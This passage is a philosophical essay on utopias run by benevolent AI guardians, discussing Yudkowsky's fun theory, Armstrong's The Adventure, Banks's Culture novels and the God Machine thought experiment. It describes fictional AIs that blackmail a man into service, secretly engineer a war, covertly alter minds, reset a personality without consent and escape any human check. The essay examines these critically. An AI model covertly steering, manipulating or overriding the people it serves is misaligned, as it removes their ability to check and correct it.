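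| She earns | Total if the AI tops her up to $1 million | Total if the AI gives her $1 million regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives her far more, yet it leaves her more control, because every dollar she earns adds to what she has. A welfare payment that falls by a dollar for each dollar of wages has the same fault as the first AI.

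Yudkowsky worried that this made the value of help depend on how the AI had reached its decision. A reader suggested that the value depends on what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. That seems simpler and explains the example just as well.

Yudkowsky proposes giving people a world with better background rules, the same for everyone and simple enough to understand, and then leaving them alone. People would learn how the rules work and use that knowledge, as pilots do with gravity, rather than pray for exceptions. The rules could still be kinder than the present ones. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that touching a hot stove might still raise a blister, but that two seconds of inattention shouldn't put anyone in a wheelchair for life.

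One reader doubted that good rules could be as simple as gravity. A rule against crippling accidents, for example, seems to need a guardian after all, to recognise an accident and stop it. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict judges, despite their complicated reasoning, because people and judges think in similar ways. But he conceded that a world with gods much cleverer than people would be harder to predict. His proposal therefore works best for changes that need no supervision, such as bones that heal in a day.

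Fixed rules also take no account of bad luck. A gift of $1 million is no use to a man who needs a $2 million treatment. The guardian could make an exception for people like him, but each exception makes the rules a little harder to rely on.

### When an offer does harm

Yudkowsky argues in *Harmful Options* that an extra option can harm real people even when they know it is worse than what they have. A perfectly rational person would lose nothing, because she could ignore it. But someone who chooses one dessert from a menu of fourteen has to give up thirteen others, and loss aversion makes that hurt. A good car looks worse beside one that is faster and another that uses less fuel. Resisting temptation also takes effort.

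The evidence for these effects is mixed. A reader pointed to research that found no significant effect from larger menus, and psychologists have had trouble reproducing the results of the willpower experiments. Yudkowsky's example of a video game is more convincing. Suppose the game has an always-visible corridor that leads past every enemy and straight to the prize. Even a player who never takes it knows during each fight that the fight is unnecessary. Readers recognised this problem from real games. One complained that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can get round almost every obstacle through the ventilation system. Another found *Skyrim* more satisfying on a hard setting, but felt tempted after every difficult battle to turn the difficulty down.

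Under total care, nearly every activity has a shortcut that makes the effort unnecessary. *David Udell's Shortform* says that if people could ask a benevolent god for knowledge, studying in order to learn would be "just masochism".

Some offers are dangerous as well as discouraging. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, the law forbids no peaceful activity, and machines will help people alter their own minds. A father warns his son, who is about to come of age, that he could destroy his memory or judgement in one rash moment, and that nobody may force a cure on him. Yudkowsky admires most of Wright's world but doesn't think people should have to go their whole lives without a single lapse.

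His remedy, in "Devil's Offers", is to make dangerous things difficult. A woman may edit her own brain if she does the neuroscience herself, and for the most dangerous powers a guardian might even ban the standard textbooks. He hopes that by the time she is clever enough to do it, she will also see why she shouldn't. Knowledge is an imperfect safeguard, since an anaesthetist who understands opioids can still become addicted to them. The delay may protect her more than the knowledge does, because someone in despair can't master neuroscience in a day.

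A guardian that only declines to hand over a dangerous power doesn't seem to interfere with anyone, but one that bans textbooks clearly does, because it stops people from teaching one another. When a reader asked whom people should trust to remove their choices, Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, though he was willing to accept that a benevolent superintelligence might withhold some options. Another reader found such talk "deeply creepy and disturbing" from someone who planned to build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that parents also withhold options. Children, however, can check whether their parents were right once they grow up, and people could check a superintelligence that way only if it helped them become nearly as clever as it is.

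### A better world might be shocking

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but much of it would disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky infers that a really good future, or eutopia, would shock people today. Holden Karnofsky similarly writes in *Visualizing Utopia* that the present world with a few specific improvements sounds better but not inspiring, while a more radical utopia sounds more perfect but also more frightening.

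Yudkowsky therefore tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He believes strongly in open science, so he imagined people who consider it rude to discuss science in public, just as it is rude to give away the end of a film. After a while, he began to think they might have a point.

He adds that shocking people doesn't make anyone right, since most possible changes are for the worse. One reader wondered whether Franklin's horror might sometimes be justified. So people's disgust at a guardian's world and the guardian's assurance that they will get used to it are both weak evidence about whether that world is good. Asking how people get over the shock is more useful. Franklin could read the history he had missed, argue with the people he met and change his mind about some things but not others, whereas Sledge changed his mind because the humanoids operated on his brain.

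### One day under a guardian

Ines makes violins in a town that a kind and capable guardian looks after. The table applies Yudkowsky's rules to one of her days.

| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She carves a scroll by hand, with tools she understands | Pass | The work is difficult, and she does it by her own strength |
| A panel above her bench offers to finish the violin in a second | Fail | The shortcut is always in sight |
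| She argues with her brother over lunch, and the guardian stays out of it | Pass | She has to deal with a particular person |
| She studies for a licence to edit her own memories, which takes six years | Pass | The dangerous option is hard to reach |
| Her violin comes third in a competition, because the guardian had made sure it would | Fail | Her work couldn't change the result |
| The guardian announces that tomorrow she will be twice as intelligent | Fail | The change is too large and too sudden |

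Three passes out of six overstates how good the day is, because the rigged competition also spoils the carving. Ines works so carefully partly because she thinks it will help her win. The guardian could correct all three failures by doing less. It could remove the panel, leave the competition alone and spread the increase in intelligence over several decades, while still putting out fires and mending broken bones.

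A better version of this day could meet all six criteria even if Ines had never agreed to the guardian and had no way out. Yudkowsky says in *31 Laws of Fun* that people shouldn't be the pawns of more powerful gods, and he regrets that citizens of modern states have so little control over their politics. But most of his rules concern what makes a life enjoyable and don't settle whether a guardian had the right to arrange it.

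### Objections to the laws

A guardian that can edit minds could remove boredom instead of providing novelty or challenge. One reader made this argument in the discussion of *UtopiaBench*, a proposal from around the start of 2026 for ranking descriptions of good futures. The reader argued that people value variety and independence only because of how their brains reward them. If someone could rewire the brain's reward circuits, the best outcome would then be constant bliss for everybody, apart from a few AI systems that kept the machinery running.

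This argument would make bliss worthless as well as independence, because people's liking for both comes from the same circuits. The reader also assumes hedonism about wellbeing, but most students in the experience-machine studies would not have plugged in for pleasure alone. Small changes are harder to object to. If Ines asks for a little more patience with sanding, it is hard to see what she loses.

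People also differ in how much they want to do for themselves. Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, objected to making self-reliance compulsory. She did not want to "eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah" while she worked out how to fire pots to cook in. She likes using tools that other people have made, and if she had to whittle a flute before she could play one, she would just sing. A reader suggested that the world could give her the flute at the start and let her earn everything else by playing it. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Yudkowsky never meant the laws as rules for an AI to enforce. He read the essays as teaching people to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias. That is true of much of the list, but Yudkowsky does discuss what a superintelligence should allow, so Alicorn had some reason to worry.

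Simple arithmetic supports her. If each of the 31 laws suited 95 per cent of people, and tastes were independent, only about one person in five would be happy with all of them. Tomasik observes that some people's utopia would be far from utopian for others. Making every law optional doesn't quite solve the problem, because each opt-out is also a shortcut that people can see. Separate communities with different rules might work better, as long as people could move between them.

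The laws may also reflect the tastes of one subculture, since many of the examples come from video games and science fiction. One reader pointed out that people in published utopias never watch videos of kittens, though people in a real one would want to spend hundreds of hours doing so. Another had read *Brave New World* and looked forward to living there, apart from the treatment of the lower castes. Yudkowsky tried to escape his own preferences by imagining a world that offended him, but he also chose what was offensive about it. Wanting friends and wanting to get better at things are surely common far beyond his readers, though wanting to make one's own flute may not be.

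The reader who mentioned kittens also remarked that a world war makes a good story, while the best way to settle a real international dispute is months of negotiation over a boring document. Yudkowsky acknowledges in places that stories and real lives have different needs. For instance, he leaves open whether people should abolish pain, but says that a story can't do without it. His evidence for the laws is mostly anecdotes, games and experiments he half remembered, so they aren't research findings. Some would be easy to test. A researcher could give two groups the same game, add a visible shortcut for one group, and see which group enjoyed it more.

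### "The Adventure"

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, has written several utopias. The site that ran an extract from one of them, "Just another day in utopia", introduced it as a blend of Banks and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. *The challenge of writing utopia* explains the harder task he set himself for the next one. The society could have no hidden flaw and no enemy, and it had to be a good place to live even for internet trolls and fanatics. He says the fun theory essays inspired much of this later utopia.

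In *The Adventure* (2020), an old man called Grant dies alone in bed and wakes, young and healthy, in a room full of escaping goblins. His granddaughter hands him a butterfly net and tells him to catch them. She has arranged the chase so that he will enjoy being alive before he has time to worry about it. His new world is a simulation where superintelligences called the Powers oversee human society. Its constitution promises that people who take the time and make the effort will become what they desire.

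Grant demands full control of his own mind at once, and his granddaughter warns him and then gives it to him. He sensibly begins by making himself a little more cautious. The added caution makes him see more dangers, so he raises it again and again. When she returns, he is hiding in giant armour inside a fortress hundreds of kilometres long, with nuclear weapons pointed at her. She resets his personality without asking him. This is probably the clearest illustration in fiction of why Yudkowsky wants changes to minds to be small and slow.

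Later, Grant wants to enter politics in the Eternal City, built on the site of Rome. Tourists can visit for a token payment, but anyone who wants to join its politics must complete a personal challenge. Grant's is to cross a hundred kilometres of desert full of killer sandworms with two companions. He spends ten years studying the worms and keeps putting off the run because they fascinate him. He has removed his own angst, but he still gets a message whenever angst would have made him act, and one of these messages finally gets him to stop delaying. Armstrong seems to recognise that people who edit out an unpleasant feeling may need something else to serve the same purpose.

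The granddaughter's defence of the reset is less reassuring. She says that it would be acceptable under most moral systems, that Grant would soon have stopped being recognisably human, and that he will give his permission afterwards. He does, but with a mind she has just restored, and the experience-machine studies suggest that people approve more readily of what has already happened to them. The Powers also arrange things so that people will most likely choose good or nearly good options, which looks rather like the AI that tops up a woman's earnings. A newly created superintelligence considers letting people live permanently beyond the Powers' reach, but decides against it because nobody could step in if they went bad. By the standards of *Free to Optimize*, there is still a good deal of meddling.

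One reader of Armstrong's introduction thought he had made the job harder than necessary. The reader said that most sitcoms already take place in something like utopia, since nobody is at risk of dying and the characters worry about small changes in their standing with one another.

*UtopiaBench* proposes rating futures on how good, specific and plausible they are, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring new entries automatically. The early leader was "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so an Anthropic model was helping to judge its own company's vision. The proposer had a low opinion of both the AI voting and the leading essay, which describes separate areas of life without joining them into one coherent world. In the discussion, people mostly wanted more detail. Some readers wanted every entry to explain how people would reach that future safely. Another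 asked whether a world in which people were alive, but under the permanent control of an oversight committee, should count as a utopia.

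## Freedom in a society run by machines: the Culture novels

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live permanently under the oversight of machines far cleverer than they are, and Banks thought this would be a very good way to live. Banks, a Scottish novelist, began the series with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 and explained how the society works in a 1994 essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture*.

### What the Minds do and what people may do

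About thirty trillion people belong to the Culture, scattered thinly through the galaxy. Most of them live on Orbitals, huge rings that spin to simulate gravity. AIs called Minds run the Orbitals and the starships, some of which carry millions of passengers. Nobody needs money or a job. Banks wrote that the ships don't need humans, and that people on board are "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

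Citizens can do almost anything they like. They can switch off pain, change sex over about a year, and release drugs from glands in their own heads. They usually live for 350 to 400 years and then die, though some choose to live forever and others sleep until something interesting happens. Banks thought these freedoms would expose faults in the society. If it treated women worse than men, for example, more and more women would become men until pressure for change built up.

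The Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a machine that follows the murderer for life to prevent another killing. The drone's purpose is to protect other people, so it isn't paternalistic.

Anyone may call a vote on any issue, and everyone affected has one vote, whether human or machine. But a machine usually carries out the decision, and the humans involved act mostly as liaison officers. Votes count for less on a ship, where even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" if passengers ask for a detour to watch a supernova. According to the reference article *The Culture*, some characters suspect that the Minds steer the votes, and humans rarely seem to take part in major decisions.

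People may leave for another civilisation, but they lose the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with outsiders, makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later. Whole habitats can leave too. When the Culture voted to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, the minority who had voted against war declared themselves neutral, and many of them never rejoined.

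The Minds could read every human thought, but they consider it shameful, and this taboo is the only thing protecting those thoughts. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* breaks the taboo by searching people's memories for evidence of genocide. The other ships shun it and have given it an obscene nickname.

In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks said that his writing probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much, and added "La Culture: c'est moi". He also said that technology in the Culture is entirely at people's command, but he meant machinery that can't think or feel, not the Minds, which take orders from nobody.

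### Plans that people can't see

Three of the novels make the Culture look less free than the essay does. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Jernau Gurgeh, a brilliant game player, lets a drone help him cheat against a teenage girl. The drone has recorded him, and blackmails him into taking a job with Contact. He travels to the Empire of Azad, which chooses its emperor through a very complicated game, and plays so well that the regime collapses. He learns only afterwards that Contact had intended this. The last lines of the book reveal that the drone that kept him company in Azad was the blackmailer in disguise, which Gurgeh apparently never finds out.

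The steering of Gurgeh fails Colburn's test for covert influence, since he would hardly have given in to the blackmail if he had known that his future employers were behind it. Contact uses him to bring down a cruel empire, so the steering isn't paternalism, even if the trip also benefits him. A citizen who worried only about overprotective machines would have missed the danger of being used for someone else's ends.

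In *Excession*, a group of Minds secretly plans a war against the Affront, a species that delights in cruelty. The plotters let the Affront capture a store of old Culture warships so that the Culture will have a reason to fight. Other Minds uncover the plot. Citizens are supposed to be able to vote on a war, but the vote gives them little control if a few Minds can arrange the events that prompt it. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of a later Culture novel, observes that the real action in *Excession* takes place far above the main characters.

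Horza, the hero of Banks's *Consider Phlebas*, makes the case against the Culture. He is a shape-changer who can impersonate other people, and he fights for the Idirans although he doesn't share their religion. He prefers them because they are living creatures who run their own affairs, while the Culture has surrendered to its machines. A reader called conscious bob quotes a passage predicting that the Minds will one day start thinking how wasteful and inefficient humans are. The philosopher Joseph Heath suggests in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) that Horza's deeper complaint is that the Culture turns everything into a joke and gives nobody a serious purpose.

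Horza's prediction doesn't come true in the later novels, where the Minds go on looking after people for centuries. But his objection doesn't depend on it, because nobody in the Culture could do much if the Minds ever decided that humans were a waste of resources.

### Interference and domination

On one familiar view, a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she chooses. By that standard, citizens of the Culture are far freer than anyone alive today. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this view is incomplete. He imagines a slave whose kind master lets him live exactly as he pleases. Pettit argues that the slave still isn't free, because the master could start interfering whenever he liked.

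Pettit concludes that freedom means not being subject to another's unchecked power. He says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects. The kind master therefore dominates his slave completely, even though he never interferes. A tax inspector interferes with people every working day, but she needn't dominate them, because they can challenge her in court and vote to change the tax.

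Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. People can check a government because, in the last resort, they can overthrow it. They couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, even a friendly one that asked what they wanted and listened carefully to the answer. Sparrow thinks the AI would have to be unable to harm anyone, rather than just never want to. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and points out that making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

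The table compares the two kinds of freedom in several cases.

| Who | Does anyone interfere? | Can the person check the power? |
|---|---|---|
| A taxpayer in a working democracy | Regularly | Yes, through courts and elections |
| A citizen on an Orbital | Hardly ever | She can vote, but a machine carries out the result |
| A passenger on a starship | Hardly ever | The ship may only pretend to listen |
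| Gurgeh | Yes, in secret | No, because he doesn't know about it |
| The slave of a kind master | No | No |

The citizen on the Orbital is closer to the slave than she probably realises. Her vote might still matter, depending on whether the Minds would obey it even if they strongly disagreed. Banks doesn't describe a case that settles this.

### Well-kept pets

Sparrow takes his comparison with pets from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. A well-kept dog has good food, medical care and affection, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies. Citizens of the Culture decide all these things for themselves. They can also study, argue with a Mind and move away, so if freedom is only the absence of interference, the comparison is unfair to them.

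Comparing the Culture's citizens to pets is much fairer if freedom depends on having a check on power. In many countries, a neighbour can report a cruel owner and the authorities can take the dog away. This makes the dog safer, but the dog can't make the report itself. People in the Culture have similar protection. In *Excession*, Minds shun the *Grey Area* and expose the plotters. The Minds check one another, and humans benefit without controlling the process.

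Being able to leave gives people some power, but any other Orbital they moved to would also have a Mind in charge. Banks makes a better argument in his essay: a government can surround rebels on a planet, but ships and habitats in space are hard to control because they can move away and support themselves. The Culture itself began this way. By the time of the novels, however, a Mind runs almost every ship and habitat that could break away. The argument therefore explains why no Mind can easily rule the others, but it gives much less reason to think that the passengers are free from the Minds' control.

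Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people living with a superintelligence to fail this test and to spend their time trying to please the machine, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. Banks's characters, however, are often rude to Minds and rarely seem afraid of them. But the test is reliable only if people understand their own position, and Gurgeh was quite relaxed around the drone that had blackmailed him.

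### The God Machine

In 2012, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson published a thought experiment about what people lose if a machine has enormous power over them and hardly ever uses it. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes the machine, a computer called the God Machine that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It acts only if someone is about to decide on something terrible, such as murder, torture or rape. The person then has a change of heart or forgets the idea. The machine lets people go ahead with petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu consider interference bad in itself and think that only preventing something worse can justify it.

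A slap-drone follows a person who has committed murder but doesn't interfere with their mind. The God Machine monitors everyone before any crime has occurred and can change their intentions. The *Grey Area* also interferes with minds, but only those of a few people.

Persson and Savulescu were answering the philosopher John Harris. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Harris objected to attempts to make people more moral by biological means, drawing on the idea in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that God left people free to fall. In his later reply, *Moral Blindness* (2016), he asks whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose to be good.

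Persson and Savulescu reply that most people would still choose to be good. Suppose a man stays in a room because he likes it there, unaware that the door is locked. He couldn't have left, but he still stays freely. In the same way, a woman who rejects the idea of murder for her own reasons deserves credit, even if the machine would have stopped her. They also think the loss of freedom is small. In a passage from their original article, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they point out that the law already forbids serious crimes, and say that having no victims would outweigh any loss of freedom.

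In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), Sparrow argues that the machine takes away much more than the freedom to commit murder. It could use the same techniques to control any other decision, so everyone is in the position of the kind master's slave. The locked room example supports the claim that the man is responsible for staying, but it doesn't address Sparrow's objection, which is about who controls the lock. The woman who rejects murder can deserve full credit for her choice and still live under a power she can't check.

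Harris made a similar point when he asked who would regulate or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, which could decide borderline cases. But they would permanently forbid some acts, such as killing innocent people without their consent. If the assembly were about to vote to allow one of these acts, the machine would intervene. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies can make dreadful mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

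Under this arrangement, no one can correct a mistake in the permanent list. Suppose the designers counted switching off a ventilator as killing, even if the patient was unconscious and had no hope of recovery. The assembly might debate the question for months and agree that the designers were wrong. Just before the vote, its members would all change their minds without knowing why, whereas Sledge at least knew that the humanoids were overruling him.

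Persson and Savulescu are more convincing about moral learning. Harris complains that people would no longer learn from their mistakes, and they answer that people could still learn from smaller ones. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who describes a little girl whose parents abuse her and asks why anybody should have to learn about good and evil if it takes such suffering. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, also thinks that Harris's side has trouble explaining why the freedom to do wrong should matter more than people doing right.

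*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that the secrecy would also prevent people from giving themselves or anyone else proper credit for not committing terrible crimes. A man who has never killed anyone wouldn't know whether this was his own doing. A public record of every intervention would solve much of this problem and give the assembly something to review.

Whether a machine's unused power takes away people's freedom seems to depend on what would happen if the machine changed its policy. If its hardware could block only murder, people would have little to fear from it beyond a mistake about what counts as murder. Persson and Savulescu's machine can change any mental state, and only its rules limit which ones it changes. People under its control have lost some security even if it never interferes with them, because they could do nothing if the rules changed.

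Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would dominate people in every way Sparrow describes, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Yet many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope that God does exist. Luck also notes that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could maintain a state without domination.

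Luck's comparison suggests that domination by someone perfectly good might be worth accepting, but not that people under it would be free in Pettit's sense. It is a weaker defence of the Minds' rule than of God's, because the God in Luck's example is good by definition, whereas some of Banks's Minds start wars in secret.

### A missionary civilisation

Outsiders have even less control over the Minds than citizens do. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), Alan Jacobs reads the Culture as a liberal utopia with dark places, mostly in the work of Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service. One of his examples comes from *Look to Windward* (2000). Contact secretly encouraged a movement to abolish the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians, which led to a civil war that killed billions.

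Jacobs infers that the Minds may be good at controlling people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting everyone else. The Minds designed that language, Marain, to encourage certain ways of thinking. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that Gurgeh's personality changes when he stops speaking it. So citizens who say they are content are judging their lives in a language the Minds designed.

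Banks told Roberts that the Culture had got the Chelgrian case wrong. It admitted this, was horrified, and adjusted its statistics to make later interventions less risky. Such honesty is better than anything the humanoids offered. But the Culture decides for itself when it has made a mistake and what to do about it, and the Chelgrians had no say before the war.

Heath doubts that the Culture interferes only out of kindness. He thinks that once technology has solved the problems of producing food and keeping order, cultures compete by being attractive and by spreading, rather than by running better societies. Citizens of the Culture lack only a sense of being useful, and Contact supplies it by converting other societies to the Culture's way of life. Heath compares this to the Borg in *Star Trek*, who absorb everyone they meet, though the Culture is much more polite. A character in *Use of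 Weapons* says that the Culture seems to believe that machines should run every civilisation, and that "Fewer people want that."

In his essay, Banks says that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature copies of the Culture, and that the Culture doesn't encourage immigration because doing so looks too much like colonialism. The novels support Heath's view better than Banks's. Still, one of Heath's readers objected that every society tries to reproduce itself, so the comparison with the Borg would apply to all of them. A way of life can also spread because it is good for people, as vaccination did. Heath explains why the Culture would spread even if it benefited no one, but his explanation doesn't rule out that it benefits people.

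Boucher and McAvan (2026) argue in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that the Culture novels make government by superintelligent systems seem normal and push democratic decisions out of sight. This troubles them because several leaders of AI companies admire the books.

A harsher reading, from 2025, treats the Culture as a dystopia that has fooled its citizens. Hardly any of its trillions of people seem to be dangerous misfits, and nobody raises an army of clones, although the technology would allow it. On this view, the Minds must be shaping people, probably through their genes. The Minds also destroy any of their number that goes badly astray, which keeps the founders' values in place indefinitely.

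Much of this evidence may only show what Banks chose to write about. His essay does mention megalomaniacs, whom the Culture usually diverts into elaborate games. Defenders of the Culture add that removing a tendency to cruelty might be a cure, and that a tolerant society has to protect some of its values to survive. One of them argues that if his life depended on beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov, he would let a computer choose his moves. That is sensible in chess, where both sides know what counts as winning, but the members of a society also have to decide what they want, and a machine's skill at reaching goals can't settle that for them.

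### Who are the main characters?

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky says he thinks the Minds would be a problem even if they never interfered with anyone. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to be the heroes, but Aslan defeats the White Witch and could have led the armies without them. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having the health, wealth and long life of people in the Culture, but without any Minds to take over as the main characters. He expects many readers to prefer that life.

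He doesn't object to minds greater than human ones, but he would like people to grow into them gradually, and he finds it strange that citizens of the Culture live for four hundred years without getting any cleverer. He would also prefer the first superintelligence not to be conscious, so that it wouldn't be a rival character. He doesn't think Contact's good works can give people a purpose, because a Mind could do the same work better and faster, and one day there may be nobody left to rescue.

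One reader replied that humans need the Minds to protect them from conquerors. That is a good reason to have a powerful protector, but the protector needn't be a person. The same reader argued that Minds might still gain from human work, because two countries can both profit from trade even when one is better at making everything. Someone answered that humans use up resources that could go into building another Mind, which would produce far more.

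A stronger objection is that some people won't want to grow gradually. Out of billions, somebody will want to become a Mind at once, and will then overshadow everyone else as Banks's Minds do. Yudkowsky would have to hold that person back because the others weren't ready, and so interfere considerably with someone who has harmed nobody.

A person can also be overshadowed without being dominated. An amateur pianist who lives near a great one may feel discouraged, but the great pianist has no power over her. Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, even though they know that almost any Mind could do it better. They also still want art made by other people. In *Look to Windward*, citizens trade dinner invitations and camping trips for seats at an upcoming concert by the Chelgrian composer Ziller, although they could watch a perfect simulation at home.

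In *Look to Windward*, the composer Ziller asks the Mind that runs the Orbital whether it could write music as good as his. It says it could, and compares him to a climber who struggles up a mountain and finds that other people have flown to the top for a picnic. Composing can still be worth the effort. But the Mind also runs the Orbital where people live, and they have no way of removing it if it ever decides to restrict what they do.

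## How much a story can show about what is good for people

Banks decided both how the Minds treat people and how people feel about it, as every writer of such a story does. Aurora cries because Williamson wrote it that way, so her tears are not evidence that a real woman in her place would be unhappy. The reader's judgment is the only one the author doesn't write, and authors can influence that too.

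### Three uses of a story

People may use these stories in an argument to show that something is possible, to find out what people value, or to predict what will happen. Each use needs a different kind of support.

A story can most easily show that something is possible. "With Folded Hands" shows that a machine that sincerely wanted to protect people could still make them miserable. One coherent exception is enough to refute a claim that something could never happen, however unlikely the exception is. But an author can't make everything true in a story just by stating it. *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* examines cases in which readers refuse to take an author's word, and traces them to concepts that apply only because of more basic facts. Readers accept Williamson's statement that the humanoids are black and fast, but if he had also said that Aurora's life was going splendidly, they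 would have asked what made it so.

A reader who recoils when the humanoids take Aurora's needles may conclude that autonomy is part of a good life. That conclusion follows only if the reader is reacting to the loss of choice rather than to something else in the scene. The reaction should also survive changes to the rest of the story, and the case is stronger if other readers share it. Finally, the reaction has to be a judgement about how well Aurora's life is going. Many readers may think only that the humanoids have no right to take the needles.

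Predictions need the most evidence. Anyone who says that helpful machines will end up confiscating needles has to know how people build and control such machines, and what has happened under similar arrangements before. The story contributes only what its author imagined, which has some value if the author knows the subject.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) argues against using stories to make predictions. LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. He complains that more than half the time when he mentioned advanced AI, people immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve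 AI* that every article about the institute's early work on the subject had a Terminator in it.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that stories can't express probabilities. He parodies a story that tries to, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A real author has to choose one weapon, along with many other details, and readers then refer to all of them by a short name, as if they were a single possibility. A forecast based on "With Folded Hands" might need five things to come true: capable robots, one brain controlling them all, no way to alter it, no value placed on enjoyment, and surgery for the discontented. If these are independent, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent when each has an even chance, and about 33 per cent when each has an 80 per cent chance.

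He also objects to starting with the story. He calls the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition", meaning that it needs 100 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Each bit doubles the odds, so they start at about one in 10^30. It takes 98 bits to raise the probability to one in five, and only seven more to reach 97 per cent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to single out the idea as worth discussing, and someone who asks "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step.

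He concedes that people don't believe the films, since nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But they treat the films as precedents, much as they might cite a war in fourteenth-century Italy. He caught himself doing this too. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

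The essay's argument against using stories to predict is convincing, though a story can still raise a possibility that nobody had considered, which people can then investigate properly. The argument is much weaker against the other two uses, because an exception to a general claim doesn't have to be likely, and a reader can learn what she cares about from a situation that will never happen. Yudkowsky himself published the story "Failed Utopia #4-2" little more than a year after the essay.

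### Trouble makes a better story

In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky recalls that as a child he couldn't write fiction because he made things go well for his characters. He overcame this with advice from professionals, such as Jack Bickham's rule that "every scene must end in disaster". In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) report a similar effect in a test on thirty-eight students. One story was a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In a second version of the same length, a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle. Readers felt more absorbed in the murder story, which scored 74 on a scale from 15 to 105, compared with 62 for the second version.

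Writers have a good reason to avoid contented worlds. A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how the ethisizer almost broke story*, gives two rough counts of utopias and dystopias. A list in the anthology *Brave New Worlds* had 20 notable utopias and 153 dystopias, and Wikipedia's lists had 97 and 274. Anyone who treated these lists as a sample of possible futures would conclude that between 74 and 88 per cent of them turn out badly. The anthology collects dystopian stories, so its list was probably never balanced, but Wikipedia's lists also have more dystopias than utopias.

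The few utopias that get written tend to be unappealing. Orwell thought this was because people can hardly imagine happiness except as relief from something worse, as when a poor family in Dickens sits down to a roast goose. Yudkowsky's explanation is that writers have to exaggerate every feeling to get it across on paper, and pain is much easier to exaggerate than pleasure. If he is right, a society that is dull to read about could still be delightful to live in.

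He also considers the argument that the dullness matters because a world without pain has no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about. He answers that few people find their lives empty because no assassin has shot at them lately. But the argument attracts him a little. The future he prefers would still have broken legs and broken hearts, though no broken people, and he mentions that people could write stories about it. He admits that he may like this future only because it would differ less from the present.

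Authors also tend to add a sign of corruption that settles the matter before the reader has thought about it. The clearest example is the wearers' wasted brains in Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring". One early commenter called them a signal "as subtle as no longer enjoying classical music". Another suggested that Alexander was committing dystopian fallacies he had complained about himself, and added that it is easier to get away with a bad argument in a mysterious parable than in a clear essay. A reader can correct for this by imagining the story without the sign. If she would still feel uneasy had the wearers died with healthy brains, that unease is better evidence about what she values.

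### What absorbed readers come to believe

Green and Brock tested whether absorption in a story, which they called transportation, changes what readers believe about the real world. They gave the murder story to ninety-seven students, telling some that it came from a newspaper and others that it was fiction. The more absorbed students thought stabbings were more common, scoring 11.4 on an index made from two questions with eight possible answers each, compared with 10.3 for the less absorbed students. They also tended to want tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that result was less certain. Whether the story was presented as news or fiction made almost no difference.

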